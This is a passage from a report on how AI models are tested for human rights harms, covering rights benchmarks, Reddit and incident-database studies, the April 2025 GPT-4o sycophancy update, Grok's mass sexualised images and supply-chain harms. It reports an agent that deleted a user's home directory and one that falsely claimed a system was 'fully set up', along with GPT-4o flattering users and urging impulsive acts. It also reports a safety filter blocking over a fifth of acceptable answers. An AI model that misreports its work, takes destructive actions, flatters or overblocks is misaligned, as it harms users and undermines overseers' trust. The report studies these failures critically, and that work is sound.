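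Gemini 3 scored 57.7% overall, GPT-5 53.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 50.8% and Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open model, 33.9%. The models were much better at recalling rules than at using them. Claude chose the right article 77.4% of the time, but no model ranked the rules correctly in more than 24% of cases, partly because Thais and colleagues set a strict pass mark for that task.

Some model answers marked wrong may be defensible, because experts had doubts about some of the questions. Thais and colleagues recruited 16 human rights experts to check the scenarios and questions, but so many dropped out that three scenarios received no ratings. The experts gave passing grades in only 63% of their ratings of the ranking questions and 73% of their ratings of the questions about the type of failure.

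The marking of remedies is even weaker. Thais and colleagues used software that represents texts as numbers and measures how similar they are, and passed any answer close enough to a reference list. To set the pass mark, they had two people rate 40 answers, but the raters' agreement on which answers were good enough was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.02). On answers not used to set the pass mark, the software's agreement with the human verdicts had a kappa of 0.12. The models' scores of 52% to 63% for remedies are therefore almost no evidence of whether the remedies were any good.

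Remedies are also where the residents' own views would help most. Some might want the standpipes mended this month, while others might prefer to wait for a pipe to every house. Because Aqualess Heights is fictional, the test has to rely on its reference list instead.

### Approving of restrictions

A model can describe the law accurately and still endorse ignoring it. Samway and colleagues tested how readily models endorse government restrictions on rights. They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios covering 24 articles of the Declaration, with mild and severe restrictions in ordinary times, civil unrest and natural disasters. They then translated the scenarios into seven more languages, for a total of 1,152. The models gave free-text answers, which GPT-4.1 scored from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

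All eleven models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political rights, such as a fair trial. Most also accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The average acceptance score for GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. With a system prompt to defend government authority, Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 2.27 to nearly 5, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at about 2.4.

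A high score can be justified, because human rights law lets governments limit many rights when they have good reason, for instance by closing roads after an earthquake. The models approved of more restrictions during natural disasters. The gap between languages is harder to defend, because the scenario was the same each time. Google Translate may have altered the tone, but Samway and colleagues translated the scenarios back into English and found that the meaning had mostly survived, though this was less certain for Zulu. Interviews would be unlikely to reveal this gap, because it only shows up when someone asks a model the same questions in several languages.

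The response format also affected the results. Samway and colleagues compared eleven models with four people on 20 scenarios. When the models picked a number from 1 to 5, none differed significantly from the people. When they wrote out their answers, nine did, which a lab using only the quicker format would have missed. Most of those nine were more willing than the people to accept restrictions.

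In every scenario, the government restricts the rights of "people". Samway and colleagues chose this word to keep the scenarios general, but it doesn't identify the rights-holders, and the same restriction can affect them differently. A night-time curfew may only keep an office worker from going out for an evening, while a cleaner who works nights may lose her job. The scenarios also can't show whether a model would accept a curfew more readily if it applied only to migrants.

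### A death threat and Article 9

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, covers the whole Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two researchers wrote 1,124 questions, put them to four models and sorted the 4,496 answers by whether they upheld the relevant article. Half the questions called for a yes or no and a short explanation. The rest used scenarios, dilemmas and loaded assumptions to draw out a model's reasoning. One question was whether a government should seize an indigenous burial ground to build a hospital for 50,000 people.

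| Model | Aligned | Partially aligned | Misaligned | Refused or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 73.1% | 15.6% | 11.2% | 0.1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.4% | 12.5% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.8% | 15.5% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Fanar 2 | 50.3% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 12.5% |

Fanar, Qatar's national model, has the lowest misalignment rate, partly because its safety filter blocked many answers. It comes from the university where four of the five researchers work.

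Misaligned answers tended to justify a forbidden conclusion by appealing to efficiency, safety or consent, and rarely rejected a right openly. ChatGPT, for instance, would have let a death row prisoner volunteer for medical experiments, out of respect for the prisoner's autonomy. Raad and colleagues marked this as misaligned because they hold that consent has no legal standing in that situation, a rule that grew out of past abuses. A legal text can help in a case like this because the answer sounds humane, and a tester who didn't know the history might well pass it.

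Other labels are less convincing. One question concerned a person who had made credible public death threats but had not yet hurt anyone. Grok and Gemini both supported detention with oversight by a judge. Raad and colleagues marked both answers as misaligned, saying that Article 9 explicitly prohibits detaining people for what they might do. But the article prohibits only "arbitrary arrest, detention or exile", and in many countries a credible death threat is itself a crime. Article 3 also gives everyone a right to life and security, yet the label gives no weight to the safety of the person threatened, who could be the woman in the refuge.

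The two researchers who wrote the questions also marked the answers. They agreed on 81.9% of 270 answers that both had marked, with a weighted kappa of 0.80. This shows that they read the Declaration in much the same way, but not that they read it correctly or that people who have made or received a death threat would agree with them.

Raad and colleagues then used models to label the answers. On clear cases, the best model scored 89.8% on a standard measure of agreement with the human labels. On 711 borderline answers, the label depended mostly on which model did the labelling. Given the same detailed instructions, ChatGPT labelled 62.3% of these answers misaligned, while Fanar labelled 90.8% of them aligned.

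### Whether ordinary tests miss these failures

Raad and colleagues write of existing safety tests that "the most consequential misalignments pass conventional filters unnoticed". They reason that these filters look for obvious signs such as slurs and incitement, which a polite argument for abolishing a right lacks. This is plausible, but they don't compare UDHRBench scores with conventional benchmark scores for the same four models, so they can't show that a model that fails UDHRBench would have passed a conventional benchmark. Kim, Tanase and Mallon at least ran two moderation tools on the answers that their disabled judges had called harmful.

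UDHRBench accidentally provides some evidence against the claim that ordinary safety filters can't detect the failures it tests for. When Fanar acted as a judge, its safety filter blocked some of the answers. The published counts for the first round of judging imply that it blocked 692 of the 1,098 misaligned answers (63%) and 486 of the 2,258 aligned ones (22%). The filter may have been reacting to subjects such as torture rather than to the reasoning, and a filter that blocks more than a fifth of good answers would be frustrating to use.

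It is also unclear to whom the misalignments are "most consequential". Raad and colleagues didn't ask rights-holders which failures mattered to them, and the labels show whether an answer conflicts with an article, not how much anyone would suffer. Raad and colleagues warn that the questions are more confrontational than everyday prompts, so Grok's 42.1% is not the rate at which its users encounter misaligned answers.

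Some conventional tests cover more than toxic language. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) has 5,694 prompts based on AIR 2024, a taxonomy of 314 specific risks that researchers compiled from 8 sets of government rules and 16 companies' policies. The risks include discrimination, violations of privacy and the disempowerment of workers. To show that human rights law adds something, researchers would need to compare it with a list this long.

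### One missed document, two explanations

*Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, 2026), a paper by three Google employees, makes that comparison using 100 simulated failures by AI agents. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, judged each failure under AIR 2024 and under a taxonomy built on the Declaration and core human rights principles. Drawing on human rights practice, the researchers also instructed the models that disadvantaged people need extra protection and that irreversible harm calls for extra caution.

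In one example, an inventor asks an agent whether a new self-locking surgical stitch is original enough to patent. The agent overlooks a description of something similar in a Japanese manual and wrongly concludes that the new stitch is original enough.

Both taxonomies revealed the mistake. AIR 2024 classed it as advice in a heavily regulated industry, and the feedback was to call the findings preliminary, add a legal disclaimer and refer the inventor to a patent attorney. The human rights taxonomy classed it as a concern about the right to health, because a patent could keep an affordable medical device from patients. The feedback in that case was to consult clinical, toxicological and legal experts and to consider licences that would keep the device cheap in poorer countries.

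Vazquez Llorente and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 failures the judges caught under each taxonomy, so they provide no evidence that human rights law helps a judge detect failures that AIR 2024 would miss. They claim instead that human rights law offers insights "that extend beyond capturing agentic failures".

The patent example partly supports this. Patients never used the agent, but the human rights taxonomy included them in the assessment and AIR 2024 did not. Neither remedy, however, addresses the incomplete search that caused the problem. Instructing the agent to check foreign-language manuals, or to disclose that it hadn't, would help both the inventor and the patients. The attorney whom AIR 2024's disclaimer recommends might also find the manual, and then no patent would restrict access to the device.

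The explanation matters more in training than in testing. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues want to use such feedback to reward models during training, and a model that learns to add disclaimers may behave differently from one that learns to consider patients. They haven't trained a model this way yet, so the difference is a prediction. If it appeared, it would be hard to tell whether it came from the Declaration or from the two extra instructions, which a developer could add to AIR 2024 in a couple of sentences.

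One model, instructed to consider the patients, generated these guesses about their interests. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues want human rights lawyers and civil society to help write the rules that models learn from, which would give patients better-informed proxies. Patients in poorer countries might turn out to care less about licensing than about whether the stitch holds.

### From a bad answer to an injured person

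A model could pass all these tests and still give the tribunal's litigants the wrong deadline. HumRightsBench tests a model's knowledge of rights, while UDHRBench and Samway and colleagues' scenarios test what its answers endorse. Raman and colleagues come closer to measuring harm because they test a task that newsrooms use models for. But they didn't show the headlines to readers, so they can't tell whether the headlines led anyone to believe the story about the pets.

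A model's answers matter most when someone in authority uses them to make a decision. Samway and colleagues mention a court in Shenzhen where a language model helps judges draft opinions, and a British trial of models that summarise information about asylum seekers' home countries. If the court's model produces drafts that favour detention too readily, someone could lose their liberty. The likelihood depends on how often the judges follow the drafts, which a tester can learn only from the court.

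A researcher could test whether the tribunal chatbot harms litigants by giving some of them the chatbot and others the tribunal's usual help, then comparing how many in each group miss deadlines or lose good claims. Uplift studies use the same design, but their participants stand in for attackers rather than for the people at risk. The tribunal study would take months, and its result would apply to one tribunal.

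A rights benchmark can't replace that study, but it could show a lab that a new model performs worse in Hindi than the last one. It will do this less well once developers train on it. Raad and colleagues plan to publish their questions, answers and labels, which will let outsiders check the marking but also let any developer train a model to pass. A model trained on those labels would also learn to oppose detaining the man who made the death threats, although nobody has asked the people he threatened for their views.

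## Harms reported after release, set against the checks made before it

A rights benchmark assesses only a model's answers, before anyone has acted on them. After release, people act on the answers, and some report what happened. Researchers can compare these reports with the company's earlier checks to look for what the company missed.

Most of this evidence comes either from social media, where people describe their own troubles, or from databases of incidents that the public submits and editors review. The two sources lead to nearly opposite conclusions about who gets hurt.

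### Half a million complaints on Reddit

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and the University of Edinburgh, draws on 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 that concerned harm from AI. The study counted fears as well as events, provided the writer was clearly distressed, so someone terrified that deleted chats with a chatbot might leak counts alongside someone whose data did leak.

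The model then summarised each post and reduced the summaries to 1.6 million short descriptions of harm, such as "API token leaks". It merged these into 43,000 and sorted the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The whole analysis cost about $3,500 in computing, so a lab could afford to repeat it every month.

Rowe and colleagues gave the model no expert list of harms to sort by, but the result was not entirely independent of experts. The summaries drew on labels that the researchers had based partly on earlier categorisations, and the model's training data probably included published taxonomies. Keeping only the most common descriptions could also exclude a severe harm that few people wrote about.

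The first filter matters most, since everything else depends on the posts it kept. Two researchers checked 100 posts, half of them kept and half rejected. Precision, the share of kept posts that concerned AI harm, was 0.70, and recall, the share of harm posts that the filter kept, was 0.97. These figures imply 15 wrongly kept posts and one wrongly rejected post.

The recall figure flatters the filter. In the sample there was one rejected post for every kept post, but in the full collection there were about nine. If one in 50 of those rejected posts also concerned AI harm, the recall for the whole collection would be:

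$$\frac{0.70 \times 575{,}000}{0.70 \times 575{,}000 + 0.02 \times 5{,}125{,}000} \approx 0.80$$

Even 0.80 is a rough estimate, because it rests on a single misjudged post. The precision figure suggests that about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't belong in the set. Rowe and colleagues relied on the later sorting to remove these, but it put only about 22,000 posts under "other". The counts for each category are therefore approximate.

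User frustration was the largest category, with 45% of posts. It included complaints about paywalls, slow responses and badly formatted text. Hallucinations and other errors came next with 16%, then psychological distress with 14%. (A post could belong to several categories.) Half of the distress posts were about anxiety over AI in general, including its effect on jobs, rather than anything a particular system had done.

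Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so Rowe and colleagues warn that their list probably under-represents harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. They describe the method as a way to find problems that deserve proper study, which seems about right.

### What each list lacked

Rowe and colleagues compared their categories from Reddit with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert taxonomy of 24 subdomains drawn from published research. Their categories fully covered 13 subdomains, partly covered eight and missed three: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems.

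The Reddit posts only partly covered the subject that frontier labs test most carefully. Users wrote about AI-assisted cyberattacks, but the resulting list doesn't mention weapons development. Some posts touched on the missing subjects, but too few to form a category. People write about what has happened to them, and it is hard to trace a change in the climate or the economy to a particular chatbot. A lab that based its priorities on Reddit would drop its work on biological weapons and assign more staff to billing problems.

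Users reported a harm that had no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy the researchers reviewed. About 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the total, expressed grief at losing an AI companion. The posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller peaks followed changes at Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Some users wrote as if someone had died, while others said they had never wanted an AI friend and just missed the old model's tone.

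The lists' omission of grief is a failure of scope, since experts had already recognized the harm. Rowe and colleagues cite an article from June 2025, two months before the first peak, in which De Freitas and Cohen warned that users of companion apps could suffer when the service changed. The lists could have included grief without evidence from Reddit. The Reddit posts showed that the grief came within days of each change, and they gave a good idea of what would have helped, such as advance notice and a way to save old conversations.

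Privacy is a different sort of gap. MIT's taxonomy has one category for it, and the Reddit list has four:

- exposure of personal information (36,000 posts)
- surveillance (22,000)
- use of people's data for training without consent (8,000)
- leaks of company secrets (7,000)

The division is useful because the remedies differ. For example, keeping users' sessions separate doesn't help someone whose opt-out setting reverts with every software update. But the division only adds detail to a harm that experts had already listed. In their comparison, the researchers also place training without consent under MIT's heading for the devaluation of human effort, so only three of the four come from splitting up privacy.

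The posts about AI agents, which rose steeply in early 2026, come closer to showing what users know that a list might leave out. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. An agent repeatedly told another user that a system was "fully set up" when its backend didn't exist. Expert taxonomies cover failures of security and control, but Rowe and colleagues argue that users also worried about whether they could tell what an agent had done at all. A tester who sees the complete record of an agent's actions might not think of this problem, because the tester can always tell what the agent did.

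### Who was hurt in 499 incidents

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) found 499 incidents involving generative AI in two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Two of the researchers read the reports and recorded who suffered, what the harm was and what had gone wrong.

The overwhelming majority of incidents hurt someone who wasn't using the system. The most common harm was to people's autonomy, mainly through deepfakes that impersonated them, and in all but one of those cases the victim was not the user. Li and colleagues conclude that people who choose to use generative AI get its benefits at fairly little risk to themselves, while others bear most of the harm.

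They sorted the causes by the stage at which something went wrong. One incident could have several causes, so the figures overlap.

| Stage | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Developer failed to anticipate a plausible use (6) |

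Malicious use played a part in about 40% of the incidents, and a failed safety guardrail in only 13 incidents. Li and colleagues counted only six cases of unanticipated use, though they worked from public reports and couldn't see what developers had expected. Still, using an image generator to make pornography of a classmate is a predictable misuse, which suggests that many of these harms were foreseeable even if no one had tested for them.

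On Reddit, by contrast, more than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the writer. Both results can be true because the two sources collect different things. Hardly anyone files an incident report about a chatbot that forgot its instructions, and a company that loses money to a deepfake of its chief executive is unlikely to post about it on Reddit. Neither source measures what share of all AI harm falls on non-users, but together they show that a company that listened only to its customers would miss victims who don't use its products.

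Li and colleagues acknowledge biases in their data. Deepfakes make good news stories, so the databases may contain too many of them. Companies don't have to publish the faults they find during development, so the databases probably contain too few of those. The databases also define an incident as a single event, which leaves out harm that builds up slowly. When the facts were unclear, the coders assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they assumed the advice was wrong.

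Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analysed 639 AI incidents and reached the opposite conclusion, that most harmed the direct user and involved no malice. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, since the earlier analysis covered all kinds of AI. They may well be right, because older systems can't produce a convincing video of a real person. But some of the difference could come from the method, because Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues did it by hand.

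Li and colleagues also argue that tests of a model's capabilities mostly protect its users. This fits tests for hallucination, the failure that most often hurt users in their data, but not tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks, which are meant to protect other people from malicious users. There is little doubt that models can produce deepfakes, and the open question is what people will do with that capability.

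### The update that agreed with everyone

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

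OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, which had each seemed beneficial, had combined to make ChatGPT more sycophantic. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

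The update had gone through the usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
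| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

A risk can fall outside an assessment's scope, go untested, go unrecognised or go unheeded, and sycophancy in GPT-4o involved nearly all of these to some degree. The risk was within scope for OpenAI as a whole, since its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but no test before release measured it. Research on emotional reliance was under way elsewhere in the company but wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered misuse by malicious users, whereas here the user meant no harm and was the person at risk.

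The testers noticed a change in tone and style, but nobody formally flagged it as sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to good results from automated tests and user trials than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about the case the same day, thought the biggest mistake was putting those results ahead of the testers' concerns. The lack of a sycophancy test seems at least as important, because a poor score would have given the people deciding more evidence than the testers' unease alone.

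In one sense OpenAI did consult affected people, and they liked the update, but the trial was poorly suited to catching the harm. OpenAI asked users which answers they preferred, and an answer that tells you you're right is pleasant to read. The harm comes later, when someone acts on the answer. The trial also relied on totals, in which a small number of vulnerable people would barely register.

Consulting people who had lived through a manic episode, or had watched a relative go through one, might have worked better. They could have spent several days with the model, judging whether its advice would have made things worse, and would plausibly have noticed it encouraging impulsive decisions. But an expert with "sycophancy" on a list of behaviours to test could have written prompts for it in an afternoon. The case is therefore weak evidence that participation was needed, though it is much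 better evidence that user ratings are no substitute for participation.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests, let behavioural problems block a release and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early-access phase for some releases. That may help, but the volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts and may not include the people most at risk from a flattering model.

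This account comes from OpenAI itself, which doesn't say how many people the update harmed. It is unusually frank and doesn't make the company look good, which is some reason to trust it. GPT-4o also appears in the Reddit data, because the restored model was the one people mourned in August. Users can be fond of a model whether or not it is good for them, and a company that withdraws one to prevent harm can cause a different harm.

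### Undressing strangers on X

Apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude have existed since about 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a DeepLearning.AI article. It was common knowledge that AI could do this by the time xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting, on 4 August 2025. The next day, a journalist at The Verge reported that Grok Imagine had produced topless videos of Taylor Swift on the first attempt, without being asked for nudity.

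Fifteen consumer, privacy and child-safety groups wrote to American law enforcers on 14 August to ask for an investigation. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), noted that the Spicy setting didn't yet work on real photographs users uploaded. The groups pointed out that xAI could lift this limit at any moment, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

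Four and a half months later, in late December, users of X, the social network that xAI owns, began asking Grok's public account to undress women and children in photographs, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) describe in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

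Estimates of how many of the images were sexualised depend on the definition. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, examined a random sample of 20,000 and estimated that 65% of the total, or about three million, were sexualised. Its estimate also included images of men and children, and it counted swimwear as sexualised.

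The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives a total of 4.6 million images for the period, which implies about 23,000 sexualised images of children overall. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 2% of more than 20,000 images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is about four times the rate in the other sample, but it includes all images of apparent minors, sexualised or not.

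These are counts of images, and nobody knows how many people appear in them. But the scale is clearly large, since one of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image-making to people who paid for certain features. On 14 January it extended the restrictions, saying that nobody could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing any longer. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still there.

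This failure is harder to classify because xAI has not published an account like OpenAI's. The harm is unlikely to have been outside the scope of the checks, since X professed "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, European law already required it to assess such risks, and recognising the harm took no special insight. The more likely explanations are that nobody tested the feature properly or that somebody knew about the harm and released the feature anyway.

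The second possibility looks more likely, because the August warning was public, the company's owner joined in, and the company's first restriction limited the feature to paying users instead of switching it off. Some doubt remains because the 15 groups wrote to state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission, not to xAI. They were also worried about a setting that turned pictures into videos, whereas the flood consisted mainly of still photographs edited on X. It is possible, though a little hard to believe, that the people who launched the editing feature hadn't heard of the letter.

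Women who had been victims of deepfakes would almost certainly have identified the danger if consulted, but so would practically anyone else. A tester could have found it by uploading a photograph of a consenting colleague and typing one sentence. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that only affected people could have found the risk.

They might have contributed more to the remedy. One person in the Reddit data was the target of a harassment campaign in which people edited old photographs of them and posted the results as replies. Rowe and colleagues don't name the tool, though the description resembles Grok. This person assumed they couldn't stop the editing, and asked whether they could at least stop the pictures from appearing under their own posts. An expert who examined the images one at a time could easily overlook that where they appeared was part of the harm.

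The case also shows that a common way of judging risk, comparing a model with tools already available, can miss the danger added by distribution. People who would never have looked for a specialised nudification app could now make such a picture with a short reply, in front of the victim and everyone who followed her. A developer that compared Grok with existing nudification apps, as Google compares its models with other public ones, might have concluded that it added very little, since anyone determined to make such a picture could do so elsewhere. An uplift study of the image model without the social network around it would also have missed the added danger.

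The European Union did require X to examine the whole service. On 26 January the European Commission announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features and had submitted a risk report beforehand (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). These duties come from Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its own Grok investigation in October.

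Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the duty to assess systemic risks should have helped prevent the scandal over Grok's nudified pictures of women. Writing in the week in December when a new European ban on AI nudification tools took effect, she asks whether Europe needs more rules or just needs to enforce the ones it has. A duty to write a risk report protects people only if someone reads the report, or notices that it is missing, before the feature goes live.

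### The trouble with hindsight

Harms reported after release are a skewed sample, because they are the ones that got past the existing checks. Harms that those checks prevented never appear in the reports, so counting how many reported cases each method would have caught is a poor way to compare the methods.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab's models have 100 serious flaws. The lab's tests find 80 of them, and the lab fixes those before release. If anyone had asked a panel of affected people, the panel would have found 40 of those 80 flaws and 10 of the 20 that the tests missed.

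| | Fixed before release | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found by the lab's tests | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Would have been found by the panel | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Released harms are a sensible guide to what a lab should add to its checks, but a poor guide to which method is better overall. Someone who counted only the released flaws would credit the panel with catching 10 and the lab's tests with catching none, and might replace the tests with the panel. The lab would then release 50 flaws instead of 20, whereas using both would reduce the number to 10. Only running an actual panel could establish that it would catch those 10 flaws.

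Warnings have a similar problem. Once something has gone wrong, "slightly off" reads like a diagnosis. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If one update in 20 has a serious flaw, and testers are uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones, then the chance that an update which makes them uneasy really is flawed is:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.20} \approx 0.17$$

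Five out of six such warnings would be false alarms. Delaying a chatbot's new personality by a week would do so little harm that OpenAI should probably have waited anyway, but the decision to go ahead looks less foolish given that rate than it does in hindsight. The August letter about Grok is stronger evidence than the testers' unease because it made a specific prediction and named the change that would trigger it. But campaigners write many letters, and the ones that turn out to be wrong are soon forgotten.

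Blind tests of models that a company has already released could reduce the problem. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before it published its account. It could give the April version and several harmless ones to a group of experts and a group of people with relevant experience, without telling either group which was which. If the people with experience picked out the April version more often than the experts did, and didn't also condemn the harmless ones, that would be evidence that consulting them finds something experts miss.

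## Harm to workers, neighbours and others outside the model's outputs

Blind tests of released models would still not show whether a company harms people while making or running a model. Suppose two companies run identical copies of the model behind the tribunal's chatbot, one using hydroelectric power and the other burning gas beside a housing estate. Because the copies give the same answers, they get the same scores on every test of knowledge, bias or dangerous capability, even if the second company is making its neighbours ill.

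Johnston's *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) traces such harms from the mines that supply metals for computer chips to the workers who process training data. It calls them "upstream" because they arise before the model reaches its users. Some continue after release, since a data centre uses electricity every time someone asks the model a question. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *AI Training, Data Centers, and the Right to a Healthy Environment* reports that studies have also linked AI training to water use for cooling.

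### Reading violent text for ChatGPT

In January 2023, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. Johnston, who cites the story, describes the work as processing violent and psychologically harmful text to help train the model. Labelled examples train the model to avoid such text, so the job consists largely of reading it.

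A toxicity test of the finished chatbot partly measures how well those workers did their job. OpenAI could have received an excellent score because of the same work that harmed them, and no one could have detected that harm from the chatbot's answers.

Other companies have used similar labour. Johnston also cites a 2024 *Guardian* article about African workers earning just over a dollar an hour, and says that Meta has used low-wage African workers to moderate content and process training data. Journalists brought these cases to public attention.

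Low pay is easier to document than psychological harm. The South Korean students who red-teamed chatbots were distressed after 45 minutes, even with support available. A labeller may read disturbing text for months without support. The comparison is loose, because the students were reading insults about their own group, but it suggests that a decent wage alone wouldn't make the work safe.

### Following the contracts

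Due diligence can cover a data labeller because a chain of contracts connects her to the lab. The lab starts by listing the companies it buys from, including labelling firms, chip suppliers and data centre owners. It then finds out who does the work for each company, where, and on what terms. BSR's assessment of the generative AI value chain also starts with the companies that supply training data. An assessor should also speak to some workers without their managers present, since a labeller who fears losing her job is unlikely to complain in front of them.

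If the lab pays a labelling firm too little to cover a decent wage, or sets a deadline that staff can meet only by working through the night, it arguably contributes to the harm and should help to remedy it. If the lab pays generously and the firm still underpays its staff, the lab may only be linked to the harm. The lab still has leverage, because it can make counselling and shorter shifts a condition of the next contract.

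The law requires less than this. Johnston reviewed more than a dozen enacted and proposed laws on supply chain due diligence, and found that only some apply to AI companies and that the companies aren't complying with their obligations. Many of the laws focus on physical goods, so they might cover the metals in a chip but not the person who labels text, because she provides a service. The United States, where most frontier labs are based, has no comprehensive law of this kind.

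Johnston cites research suggesting that AI companies consider upstream effects to be outside their ethical and legal responsibility. In a long supply chain, each company can assume that somebody closer to the worker is dealing with any harm.

### Living beside the turbines

A data centre's neighbours usually have no contract with anyone in the supply chain, so an assessor has to look for them on a map.

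xAI used gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* page on the case describes residents who opposed the company and called for more oversight. Thousands of them said they had received fliers playing down the pollution. Justin Pearson, a state representative from that part of Memphis, accused the fliers of lying, demanded to know who had sent them, and urged residents to attend a public hearing. "Clean air is a human right", Pearson wrote, adding that the county health department had a duty to protect it.

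xAI replied in June 2025 that its temporary generators complied with all applicable laws, according to a *New York Times* story excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Elon Musk's AI Company Faces Lawsuit Over Gas-Burning Turbines* (2025).

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has also sued xAI over the gas-fired power plant in nearby Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies the company's Colossus 2 data centre. The plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*. That would probably make it the largest industrial source of these gases in greater Memphis. Earthjustice, whose lawyers are working on the case, links pollution from such turbines to asthma, heart problems and certain cancers.

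These are one side's allegations, and 1,700 tons is what the plant could emit, not a measured amount. Showing that the plant had made particular people ill would also require air readings and medical evidence.

The residents and the NAACP used a public hearing, an elected representative and a court, and didn't need access to xAI's models. The case only partly supports consulting affected people, because an engineer could calculate the likely emissions from the turbines' specifications without meeting anyone in Memphis. But residents would know better which households already have someone with asthma, and whether a promise of jobs or cleaner turbines would change their minds.

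The legal texts an assessor uses determine whether clean air is on the assessor's list. Oxford Human Rights Hub discusses the Memphis case under the right to a healthy environment, which regional human rights systems in Africa and the Americas have recognised since the 1980s. The Universal Declaration has no article on the environment, so an assessor working from it alone would have to treat the turbines as a health issue.

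### A complaint about OpenAI's emissions

Greenhouse gases affect people far beyond the data centre's neighbourhood. *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026), published by the think tank Leitmotiv, reports that Leitmotiv and the environmental lawyers of ClientEarth submitted a complaint about OpenAI to the Special Procedures of the UN Human Rights Council on 3 December 2026. The Special Procedures are independent experts whom UN member states appoint to interpret and promote human rights law.

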